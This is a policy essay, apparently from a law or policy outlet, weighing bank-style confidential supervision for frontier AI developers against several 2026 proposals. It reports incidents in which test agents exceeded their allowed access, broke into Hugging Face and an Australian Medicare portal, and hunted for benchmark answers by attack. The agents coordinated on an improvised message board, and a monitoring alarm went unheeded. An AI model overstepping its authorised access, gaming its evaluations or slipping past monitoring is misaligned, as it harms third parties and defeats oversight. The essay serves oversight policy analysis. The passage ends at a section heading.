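The two Wharton professors who called bank supervision the best framework want a government supervisor. In the passages quoted on A Plebe's Site, they say that industry fees could pay for it. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics. The blog's author replies that bank regulators missed elementary errors at the banks that failed in 2023, and that the federal government can't protect secrets from Chinese spies or from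 its own employees. Intruders read OCC examiners' email for more than a year, which gives the second objection some support.

In an essay on what he calls dedicated continuous supervision, Bennett emphasizes wide rights to information and constant attention from staff who know one company well. He argues that people wrongly picture inspectors based on the premises, as they are at American nuclear plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, so teams of the same size would need 45 to 120 people in total.

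Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, all 120 people would cost $120 million a year, or $20 million for each of six companies. A company at Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold spends fifty times that $20 million on research. Developers could easily afford the supervisors, but Thomas points out that Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power would attract some people anyway.

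Pay is one of the main practical arguments for an industry body. American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that they fund and that writes and enforces their rules. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. A broker can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to an earlier Lawfare article, every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. But membership is voluntary, and no agency supervises the forum.

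In June 2026 Google proposed a FINRA-like body called a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, published his own version and said he wanted it working before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would answer to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing the plan. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. The SEC has long experience overseeing industry bodies, but it lacks the technical staff and the arrangements for handling secrets that tests of cyber and biological dangers require. He would build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models.

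Thomas expects that an industry body left to itself would write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

Thomas also tries to protect the body from both industry and politicians. The Supreme Court has let the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he thinks independence now has to come from the body's own board. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and he wants a similar majority of independents. A new independent member would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry members. He intends this rule to select people whom both sides respect. But on a board with ten industry members, any five could block a candidate they expected to be tough on them. That veto would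 probably make the board more cautious over the years, even if nobody used it openly.

Funding raises the same worry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis after taking fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The proposals deal with this in different ways:

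- Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its money, though Google would pay directly because it rents out computing power as well as building models.
- ARI would have developers pay examination fees into a fund that the regulator runs, and would cap the share of a private examiner's revenue that could come from any one developer.
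- Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but would keep their money out of the process that defines what "safe" means.

ARI's blueprint is the closest to banking in its choice of inspectors. It proposes a dedicated government team modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. In the first phase, government staff would do all the examining. If enough competent private firms appeared, each developer would then undergo two examinations in each area of risk, one by the government and one by a government-approved firm that the developer chose. In the last phase, two private firms would examine each area, and the government would choose one of them. The government would still conduct some examinations in every phase, partly to check the private firms' work.

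ARI would let private firms decide whether a developer is following its own published safety plan, but only the government could decide whether the plan is good enough. Bank examiners make both kinds of judgement. ARI's division would at least keep the second away from firms that want the developer to hire them again. Officials can also be too lenient with a developer, so ARI would rotate the government's teams as well as the private ones, and restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine.

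### What the inspectors could see

Under Google's plan, developers would submit each model for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the model in the United States.

A review before release can miss much of what a model does inside the company. For example, a company might finish a model in January, have it write software for its own researchers until June, and submit it for testing 30 days before a July release. By then the model would have spent about five months working on the company's systems, and perhaps helping to build its successor. If it had been leaving flaws in the code, most of the damage would have happened before testing began.

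Most of the other proposals would therefore cover what happens inside the company. Thomas would have the industry body's staff audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer used them. Wills would let supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level and observe meetings. Supervisors could then learn of new abilities that a developer hadn't announced, and see how it was using its own AI tools.

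Bennett would have supervisors start with the evidence a company's own safety team relies on, such as records of a model's outputs and the reasoning it writes before answering. They might also want a "helpful-only" version of the model, one its developer hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. He sees little reason for them to inspect training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Like the Federal Reserve, his supervisors would first check how the company manages risk and look deeper only when something seemed wrong, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising test result. If they needed to study the model's internal workings, they would do so at the company's offices and would not take a copy of the weights.

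ARI wants both tests of models and examinations of companies, arguing that neither is enough alone. Tests can reveal that a model has passed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, and examinations can reveal that the company never ran the test.

The most unusual proposal in ARI's blueprint would have developers report on their use of AI to do AI research, in filings that borrow from those listed companies make to the SEC. Every quarter, each developer would tell the government how much of its computing power AI systems were using for autonomous research and what share of that research a human had checked. The developer would have four business days to report any material change in the amount of automation between quarterly reports.

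Suppose that in one quarter a developer's AI systems make 1,000 changes to its research code, and staff check 200 of them. In the same quarter a year later, the systems make 10,000 changes and staff check 500. The share checked has fallen from 20% to 5%, and the number of unchecked changes has risen from 800 to 9,500. Yet the company could truthfully say that human oversight has increased, because staff are checking two and a half times as many changes. Standard figures on changes made and checked would give an examiner a reason to visit, much as the figures in banks' regular reports do for bank examiners.

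The figures would also need consistent definitions, since a developer could make its record look better by counting ten small changes as one. ARI prefers measures that an outsider can audit, and would use developers' own estimates, such as how many researchers their AI systems are equivalent to, only as a supplement. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a simpler report, in which a developer would disclose at set intervals whether it had found major new abilities in any model it was training, storing or using. The law would then not have to define when an altered model counts as a new one.

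All of this access would depend on legal powers that outside testers don't have. In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose agreements lasting several years that would commit companies to provide both funding and access, including access to unreleased models. A company that disliked a finding then couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

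### Who would control the findings

Under bank law, supervisory findings belong to the agency. The Wharton professors seem to want the same for AI, since they argue that banks tell supervisors things the banks could never safely publish. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether disclosures would go to the public, the government or someone else. Wills proposes that supervisors start by spreading good safety practices from one developer to others. They would need some care, because a rival might learn more than the safety practice.

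ARI proposes making some of the information public and keeping some confidential. A public catalogue would hold every developer's safety plan, and developers would publish test results when they released a model. The quarterly filings on automated research would be confidential, and Freedom of Information Act exemptions would protect the trade secrets in them. Developers would publish summaries of only the part of these filings about safety, testing and oversight. The government would also publish an annual report combining the developers' figures.

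Combining figures protects each company less when there are only a few companies. If four developers file and the regulator reports that they devote an average of 20% of their computing power to autonomous research, the four shares add up to 80%. If three of them have publicly disclosed shares of 10%, 10% and 20%, anyone can work out that the fourth's is 40%. The bank agencies oversee thousands of banks, so this problem is rarely as severe for them. An AI regulator might have to publish ranges or leave some figures out, and the public would learn less.

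The blueprint would also bar penalties for a truthful disclosure alone. Like a bank, a developer is more likely to admit a problem when the consequences are milder. But ARI would still let the government use a filing to tighten a developer's reporting duties or to write stricter standards for everyone, and a company that foresaw this would have some reason to understate its progress.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of secrecy. The public would see ratings, each developer would receive the detailed findings about itself, and the government would classify details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels set before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to apply national security labels more and more widely when nobody has set limits. Publishing the ratings would reverse banking practice, since bank supervisors keep CAMELS scores secret. Because there is still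 no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, Nguyen and colleagues would have the oversight body certify a company's procedures and monitoring rather than a single model at a single time, and state plainly that its early results were provisional.

The proposals differ on what happens after a bad finding. Under Thomas's plan, a developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle with the industry body. If that failed, it could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court. Wills would give supervisors more discretion. They could begin with informal advice and go as far as delaying a release or ordering changes to a model.

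ARI would also let senior officials issue emergency orders to stop training, using or releasing a model in response to unforeseen dangers that the standards don't cover. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. Judges rarely see the private requests that bank examiners make, so on this point AI developers would have more protection under ARI than banks do.

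The table sets the proposals beside bank supervision.

| Proposal | Who looks | What they may see | Who controls the findings | Who else hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Government examiners | Everything in the bank | The agency | The bank; the public sees formal orders |
| Wills | Government supervisors | Documents, staff, meetings and unreleased models | The supervisors | Other developers, as advice on good practice |
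| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Left open | The company's riskiest activities | Left open | The public, the government or another party |
| Google | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | Models up to 30 days before release | Left open | Left open |
| Thomas | Staff of an industry body | The whole life of a model, including internal use | The industry body, subject to appeal | The federal supervisor |
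| Nguyen and colleagues | Public-interest institutions | Models, including unreleased ones | Depends on how sensitive they are | The public sees ratings; cleared officials see dangerous details |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps private firms later | Models, safety practices and quarterly filings | The federal regulator | The public sees safety plans, summaries and combined figures |

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his proposal, Wills says that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where supervision could work, and where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. Supporters of an industry body partly dispute the first, because they think a different kind of institution could do the job with less reliance on officials.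 That dispute is hard to settle while neither kind of institution exists for AI.

### What already exists

The federal government has been intervening in AI releases without any such supervisory system. According to Thomas, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. ARI complained in August 2026 that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on criteria it hadn't specified. Bank examiners also use discretion in private, but they work under statutes, ratings and written guidance, so a bank at least knows what kinds of things they look for.

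The presidential order of June 2026 didn't fill that gap, because developers can decline its cybersecurity reviews. Open Banker reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI by law as an agency within the Commerce Department.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the banks the state charters. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The office's staff will work alongside people who know how to examine companies, but the Act mainly requires developers to disclose information. ARI counts three states that require published safety plans, and objects that these laws don't guarantee the plans are any good.

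The closest equivalent to a resident bank examiner is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice things that someone testing a finished model would miss, such as staff arguing about whether a result was alarming. But unlike a bank examiner, the evaluator is there because the company promised to allow it. If the company also pays the evaluator, it can end the work by withdrawing either the money or the access. The terms the company agreed to would determine what the evaluator may tell the government or the public.

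Later that month, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes it as voluntary and says it includes internal and external reviews of the companies' work. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment to self-police and reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the president's anger, but the accord gives no one the power to demand documents as a bank examiner can.

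On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, knows the FINRA arrangement from the supervisor's side because he chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will review how agencies learn of breaches and other failures of AI systems, and what existing powers they could use to respond. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should have in overseeing AI.

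## Whether the banking arrangement fits AI developers

If Clayton's group recommends something like bank supervision, Congress will have to decide whether to copy the secrecy along with the access. It could copy only the access, by letting examiners see everything inside a developer and publish their conclusions. Defenders of bank secrecy cite the risk of runs, the need for frankness, the protection of other people's confidential information and the value of correcting problems quietly. Each of these arguments applies differently to companies that build AI models.

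Much of the evidence comes from two incidents in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the government didn't find out until September. In July, other agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

### What could stand in for a bank run

Publishing a finding about a bank might start a run, but an AI developer has no depositors. Much of its money comes from shareholders, who can sell their shares but can't demand their money back. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in cash and spends $2 billion a month more than it earns. If a bad finding scared off every new investor, the company would still have 15 months to fix the problem and win them back, compared with barely two days for Silicon Valley Bank.

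Customers can leave faster than that, and lenders might refuse to finance more data centres, but these reactions are closer to ordinary market discipline than to a bank run. A developer may even want investors to see that it is open. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* presents OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to publish more about its models' misbehaviour as preparation for its delayed share offering.

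The risk of theft is a better parallel to banking. Suppose an examiner finds that 400 employees can copy a developer's weights from a poorly guarded server. Publishing that finding would show a foreign spy where to look, and the company could never get stolen weights back. But the danger lasts only until the company secures the server, which might take a few weeks, whereas a bank's bad loans can stay bad for years. The risk justifies delaying publication, and perhaps leaving out some details permanently, but not keeping the whole finding secret for 25 years.

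The software industry already handles attack methods this way. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists circumstances that can justify publication, such as when the maker gives permission, there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or the maker is unlikely to act. But some dangerous knowledge has no fix. If a test shows that a model can give usable instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions will be just as dangerous in ten years.

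Test answers also need protection, and the Federal Reserve's former secrecy about its stress-test models is a partial precedent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some had already read the paper and code behind the test online, and most had used the code to work out the answer they were supposed to find by attacking a program. If a supervisor published its tests, models could cheat in the same way. If it kept the tests on its own computers, the models it was testing might attack those computers.

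Publication could also speed up a race among AI developers. A developer that reads about a new ability in a rival's model learns that the ability is achievable and may spend more to match it. This risk has no close equivalent in banking. However, developers already advertise their models' abilities to attract customers, so rivals would often learn little from a supervisor's report.

Supporters of secrecy are right that one leaked file could do more lasting damage at an AI company than at a bank if it contained model weights, unrepaired flaws or biological details. But these would make up a small part of what an examiner would write about a company. Much of it would concern whether staff followed procedures, noticed warnings and told the right people.

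### Frankness when companies already publish

Banks don't publish their examiners' criticisms, so it is hard to tell how frank they would be in public. AI developers' frankness is easier to judge because they publish system cards, which are safety reports on their models, and some have published embarrassing accounts of their own failures. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face quotes the reasoning that its agents wrote as they worked, including one agent's remark that its actions were "arguably unauthorized".

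Legal danger didn't stop that publication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier the same week. Other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. On 16 September the company went further and promised to publish some cases of misalignment (models acting in ways their developers didn't intend) before it could fully explain them. Its reason, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, was that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence outsiders "can examine for themselves".

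This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company chooses what to publish and when. OpenAI had known since late May about three of the six incidents it published that day. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI said there was no industry standard for what to disclose. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI had little chance of hiding it for long.

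Whether an AI developer discloses a problem depends partly, as it does for a bank, on the chance that examiners will find it anyway. That chance can differ between the two because a rumour a loan officer heard at lunch may exist only in his memory, while an AI agent's actions usually leave a log. An examiner with the right to read the logs can see what the agent did without relying on staff to tell her. She still needs staff to be candid about other things, such as a researcher's view that a test was too easy and his manager's instruction to drop the subject.

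Supporters of secrecy can point to those conversations. If staff expect to read their doubts in a newspaper, they may stop writing them down, which would harm both the company's safety work and the examiner's. That seems a good reason to protect interview notes and employees' names, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the conclusion that a company let a test continue after an alarm.

### Other people's secrets, and quiet fixes

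A developer's files contain users' conversations, customers' code and details of flaws in other companies' software. Examiners may need to read some of this material, and the people concerned have at least as strong a claim to privacy as a bank's borrowers. Protecting their privacy is therefore a reason for secrecy in AI supervision, much as it is in banking. As in banking, it doesn't justify keeping all criticism secret, because a supervisor can criticise a company without publishing its users' conversations.

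In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and that outsiders would need experts to interpret them. They would give independent auditors deep access to companies. The auditors would share full reports with the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, while the public would read a summary or a redacted version. They think an auditor's trustworthy conclusion can be useful to outsiders who never see the evidence.

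The case for letting a company fix problems confidentially depends on who is in danger while it works on the fix. In early July, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server that supplied software packages to its test machines. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, and testing resumed. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. Three days later, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

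Blaming secrecy for that would be unfair. A public announcement on 5 July wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much, because nobody knew then that it would be a target. A supervisor might have done more good by privately insisting that OpenAI keep the tests off until it understood what had happened. Private correction can work while a weakness is still inside the company, but once an agent has reached someone else's computers, the owner needs to know at once. Only the owner can check for damage and lock the agent out.

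### The people who bear the harm

Keeping bank examinations confidential requires the public to trust supervisors, but deposit insurance protects most households if supervisors miss a problem. The FDIC, which pays when a bank fails, can also read the examination reports and see signs of trouble beforehand.

Neither protection exists for AI. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and there was no public fund to pay for the damage. By the time OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A private insurer covering such organisations would have to estimate how often a developer's agents escape, but under bank-style secrecy it couldn't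 read the supervisor's findings.

Brundage and colleagues argue that users, investors, insurers and policymakers need a reliable way to check developers' promises. Hatheway (2026) goes further in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that independent institutes should publish their testing methods and results. She also objects to leaving the public dependent on the discretion of a few chief executives. Under bank-style secrecy, the public would also depend on the discretion of some officials, and outsiders could not judge how either group used it.

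One objection to sharing this information is that outsiders often can't use it. A hospital that reads about a strange result in a laboratory test might stop using a helpful tool for no good reason. This risk is a reason to explain findings well. The objection is weaker when the outsider is the victim of a break-in and the useful information is simply that it happened.

### When access would be worth having

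Access to confidential information doesn't help a supervisor much unless she can understand it, compare it with some standard and make the company act. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had most of what they needed and still acted too late, and a supervisor of AI developers would start with fewer advantages.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that bank supervision works because banks can't escape it, as they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found American supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its weights, which nobody could then recall. He adds that no domestic supervisor could reach the thousands of people in other countries who build capable models from published methods.

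Koonin is right about foreign developers, but he may exaggerate how easily the leading American ones could leave. They depend on enormous data centres, scarce chips, and American staff and customers, and a law could make supervision a condition of selling to those customers. The Commerce Department's use of export controls to make Anthropic disable a model suggests that the government already has a great deal of power, but it lacks intermediate penalties. A bank that ignores its examiner may face a lower rating, a higher insurance premium or a stalled merger long before anyone threatens its charter. Developers face no comparable steps, and the presidential order of June 2026 cannot, by its own terms, be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Congress would have to create both the licence and the smaller penalties.

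Bank examiners can start from capital ratios when they measure risk. AI companies have test scores, but an AI model may try to cheat on its tests, which a credit model doesn't do. The Hugging Face attack began as an attempt to cheat on the test meant to measure how dangerous the models were. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board during the incident. The agents' efforts didn't improve their scores.

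Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could give. Today's best practice reaches the lowest level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. At the highest level, she could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so a 12-month examination cycle would be far too slow.

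Wills, by contrast, thinks this uncertainty favours supervision. Officials don't yet know what rules to write, but supervisors can learn and adjust as they go. An examiner can ask why nobody escalated an alarm without having a measure of danger. But without an agreed measure, a company can dispute nearly any adverse judgement, and if the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell which side has the better case.

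Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, supervising them would be cheaper and each could get more attention. But the small number also weakens two protections that banking relies on. Supervisors can learn what normal practice is by comparing hundreds of banks, but comparing four AI companies would give them little basis for judging it. And an official who hopes for a job in industry would have only a few possible employers, all of them companies she has been supervising.

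Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. For a supervisor, computing power may matter as much as staff. The week before it appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day, using about 7,000 specialised chips, to have AI models search roughly 50 petabytes of records for past misbehaviour. Over a year that would cost more than $180 million, while supervisors for the whole American industry might cost about $120 million.

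An agency is unlikely to repeat such a search by itself, so it would have to sample the records or use the company's own results. If it used those results, it would be relying on the company's models to find incidents involving the company's models. Bank examiners similarly depend on banks' own validators. An AI supervisor could reduce the problem by choosing some samples itself and checking whether the company's search had found the same incidents.

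### The government's other jobs

Bank agencies have conflicts of interest too, but the government seldom needs a particular bank to win a war, and it might need a particular AI developer. It buys AI, promotes the industry abroad and has intelligence agencies that want the best models. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Koonin wants the government to treat American leadership in AI as a goal in itself, and an agency with that goal has a reason to be lenient with the leading developer.

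Hatheway writes that in May 2026 officials were considering whether to put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge of reviewing new models. Hatheway also points out that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

Suppose a supervisor's test shows that a model can break into a common type of phone. A safety official would want the developer to fix the model and the phone's maker to fix the flaw in the phone. An intelligence official might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government already has a formal process for weighing such choices, and most of the decisions are secret. If the supervisor's findings are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether she stayed quiet to protect the public, the company or an intelligence operation.

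Supporters can answer that this is a reason to put supervision in a separate agency with some independence, as the Wharton professors seem to want. They can add that security agencies will deal with AI companies whether or not a supervisor exists, and that a supervisor with a safety mandate would at least bring someone whose job is safety into those discussions. That seems right, but it depends on the agency's independence, which the courts and recent presidents have made harder to guarantee.

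### A company's facts and an examiner's findings

The rules on confidential supervisory information let a bank publish its own records but not its examiner's opinion of them. Under the same rules, OpenAI could still have published its accounts of both incidents, but not a supervisor's criticism of its response or any tests it ran at the supervisor's request.

The second part could mislead the public. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds that it breaks into a simulated company network in 10% of attempts, and publishes the figure. In April an examiner asks the developer to repeat the test with more time allowed, and the model succeeds in 40% of attempts. The April result would be confidential supervisory information (CSI). The public would see only the 10% figure, although the developer and the government would both know it was too low. The developer could repeat the test on its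 own initiative and publish the new result, but it would have no obvious reason to.

The table shows when people learned the main facts in three 2026 cases, and when a supervisor with a bank examiner's access could have learned them.

| Case | Company knew | Outsiders affected knew | Public knew | Supervisor could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Warning signs in late May; its own responsibility on 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | The attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Late May |
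| Medicare portal | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | By 12 August |
| Treasury meeting on Mythos | Before 7 April | Five banks on 7 April | The model's abilities on 7 April; the meeting within days | Before 7 April |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July didn't know about the board or grasp its significance.

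An examiner with full access might have connected these facts in the few days between the incident of 5 July and the attack on Hugging Face. She could have read the May observation and the June alert, then asked the July team whether they had seen either. But we can't say she would have, since the OCC's examiners inside JPMorgan didn't follow up when a risk measure halved.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, that it did not know whose agent it was, and that it had gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A supervisor would have had another chance to act that afternoon and could have asked every large developer whether the agent was theirs. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face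 had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. It hired two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their published 91-page report therefore leaves out the May observation, the June alarm and the meetings after the server crash. A government examiner could have chosen which dates to investigate, but under bank rules she could not have published what she found.

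Public disclosure probably also helped other companies. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A supervisor could have privately told every developer to search its records, which might have uncovered the same incidents, but the victims would then have depended on the supervisor to make the companies tell them. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said more broadly that no company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. He isn't neutral, because his company's business depends on openly shared models.

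### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the clearest example of outsiders learning too late. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of old test and training runs. It then waited another 29 days before emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public.

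Services Australia's staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

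OpenAI's new reporting framework appeared on 16 September with six incidents, but the Medicare breach wasn't one of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". This is reasonable because victims need time to fix a security hole before it becomes public, but it means the public hears last about the incidents that had the greatest effects outside the company.

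An American supervisor reading OpenAI's incident records could have known about the breach by 12 August and told the company to contact the Australian government that week. Bank-style secrecy rules would have allowed OpenAI to do so, because the information about the breach was its own, but would not have required it. The supervisor would have had discretion over whether to pass on the news herself, and her agency's first duty would have been to Americans. In banking, separate rules require disclosure in some cases of this kind. Since 2022 a bank has had to tell its federal regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and other rules govern when it must tell customers whose data has leaked.

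Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told the Australian inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the breach without OpenAI's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, acknowledged that the government's own systems had missed it and said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

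The emails also show that officials wanted control over the news. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He may only have wanted time to finish the repairs. The public could read his message because a senator had asked for the documents. If an Australian AI supervisor had written it, and bank-style secrecy had covered its dealings with OpenAI, the senator's request would probably have failed, and nobody outside would know how long each side had waited.

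### The April meeting at the Treasury

The meeting on 7 April was a different kind of case because the government already had the information and had to decide whom to tell. Bessent and Powell called in the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview. JPMorgan's chief executive couldn't attend, but his bank already had access to the model.

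Anthropic announced on the same day that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so most of the danger was publicly known. What the two officials told the banks to do about it remained private. Reporters knew about the meeting by that Thursday. Notice & Comment says the Treasury and the Federal Reserve both declined to answer press inquiries, but CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* includes a statement from a Treasury spokesman, who described the government's preparations only in general terms.

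Other details came out piecemeal. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, told Fox News that officials were taking every step to protect people, including having Anthropic hold back the public release while they worked things out (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). Anthropic had presented the delay as its own decision. In late June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems had contributed to Bessent's concern. Smaller banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same software, but they could only follow this in the news and couldn't question the Treasury secretary.

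Notice & Comment focuses more on the risk to the banks that did attend. Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable if they ignore a clear warning about a central risk, and no court has decided whether a private warning from the Treasury secretary counts as one. Without a written record, neither a bank nor a shareholder suing it could prove what the officials said. The article proposes that the agencies write a summary for the banks' boards, protect it with the bank examination privilege, and also invite the largest energy and healthcare organisations.

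A written summary would be an improvement on an unrecorded conversation, because a judge could read it and, for good cause, order its release. The public would still learn nothing from it unless it was released. It is also unclear how far CSI rules would cover the Treasury secretary's remarks, since the Federal Reserve's rule protects what the Federal Reserve creates in supervising banks, and the secretary doesn't supervise banks.

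### Is secret oversight better than none?

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still prefer confidential oversight to the present arrangement, under which a company decides what officials see. Koonin doubts that bank-style supervision can control AI worldwide, but he prefers it to the present arrangement for domestic use. He would require developers to keep detailed records of their systems' abilities, tests and incidents for a designated government body to read in confidence, and he sees merit in letting officials require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He also warns that record-keeping could turn into "compliance theater".

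The Hugging Face case supports him up to a point. Someone outside OpenAI with the right to read its alerts and the power to stop a test might have prevented the attack without publishing anything, but nobody had that right. Politics may allow only secret oversight or none, and a developer that would fight public findings in court might tolerate private ones.

But secret oversight can also displace better safeguards. A company could stop publishing incident reports on the grounds that the regulator already has them, and legislators might feel that they had dealt with the problem. Customers might trust a supervised company more without knowing whether its supervisor was satisfied. Hatheway objects that reviewing a model without any consequence isn't meaningful oversight, and under full secrecy outsiders couldn't tell whether a review had led to one. So whether secret oversight is better than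 none depends on whether developers keep publishing at least as much as they do now. American developers publish most of this information voluntarily and could stop.

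## Ways to keep the access and publish more

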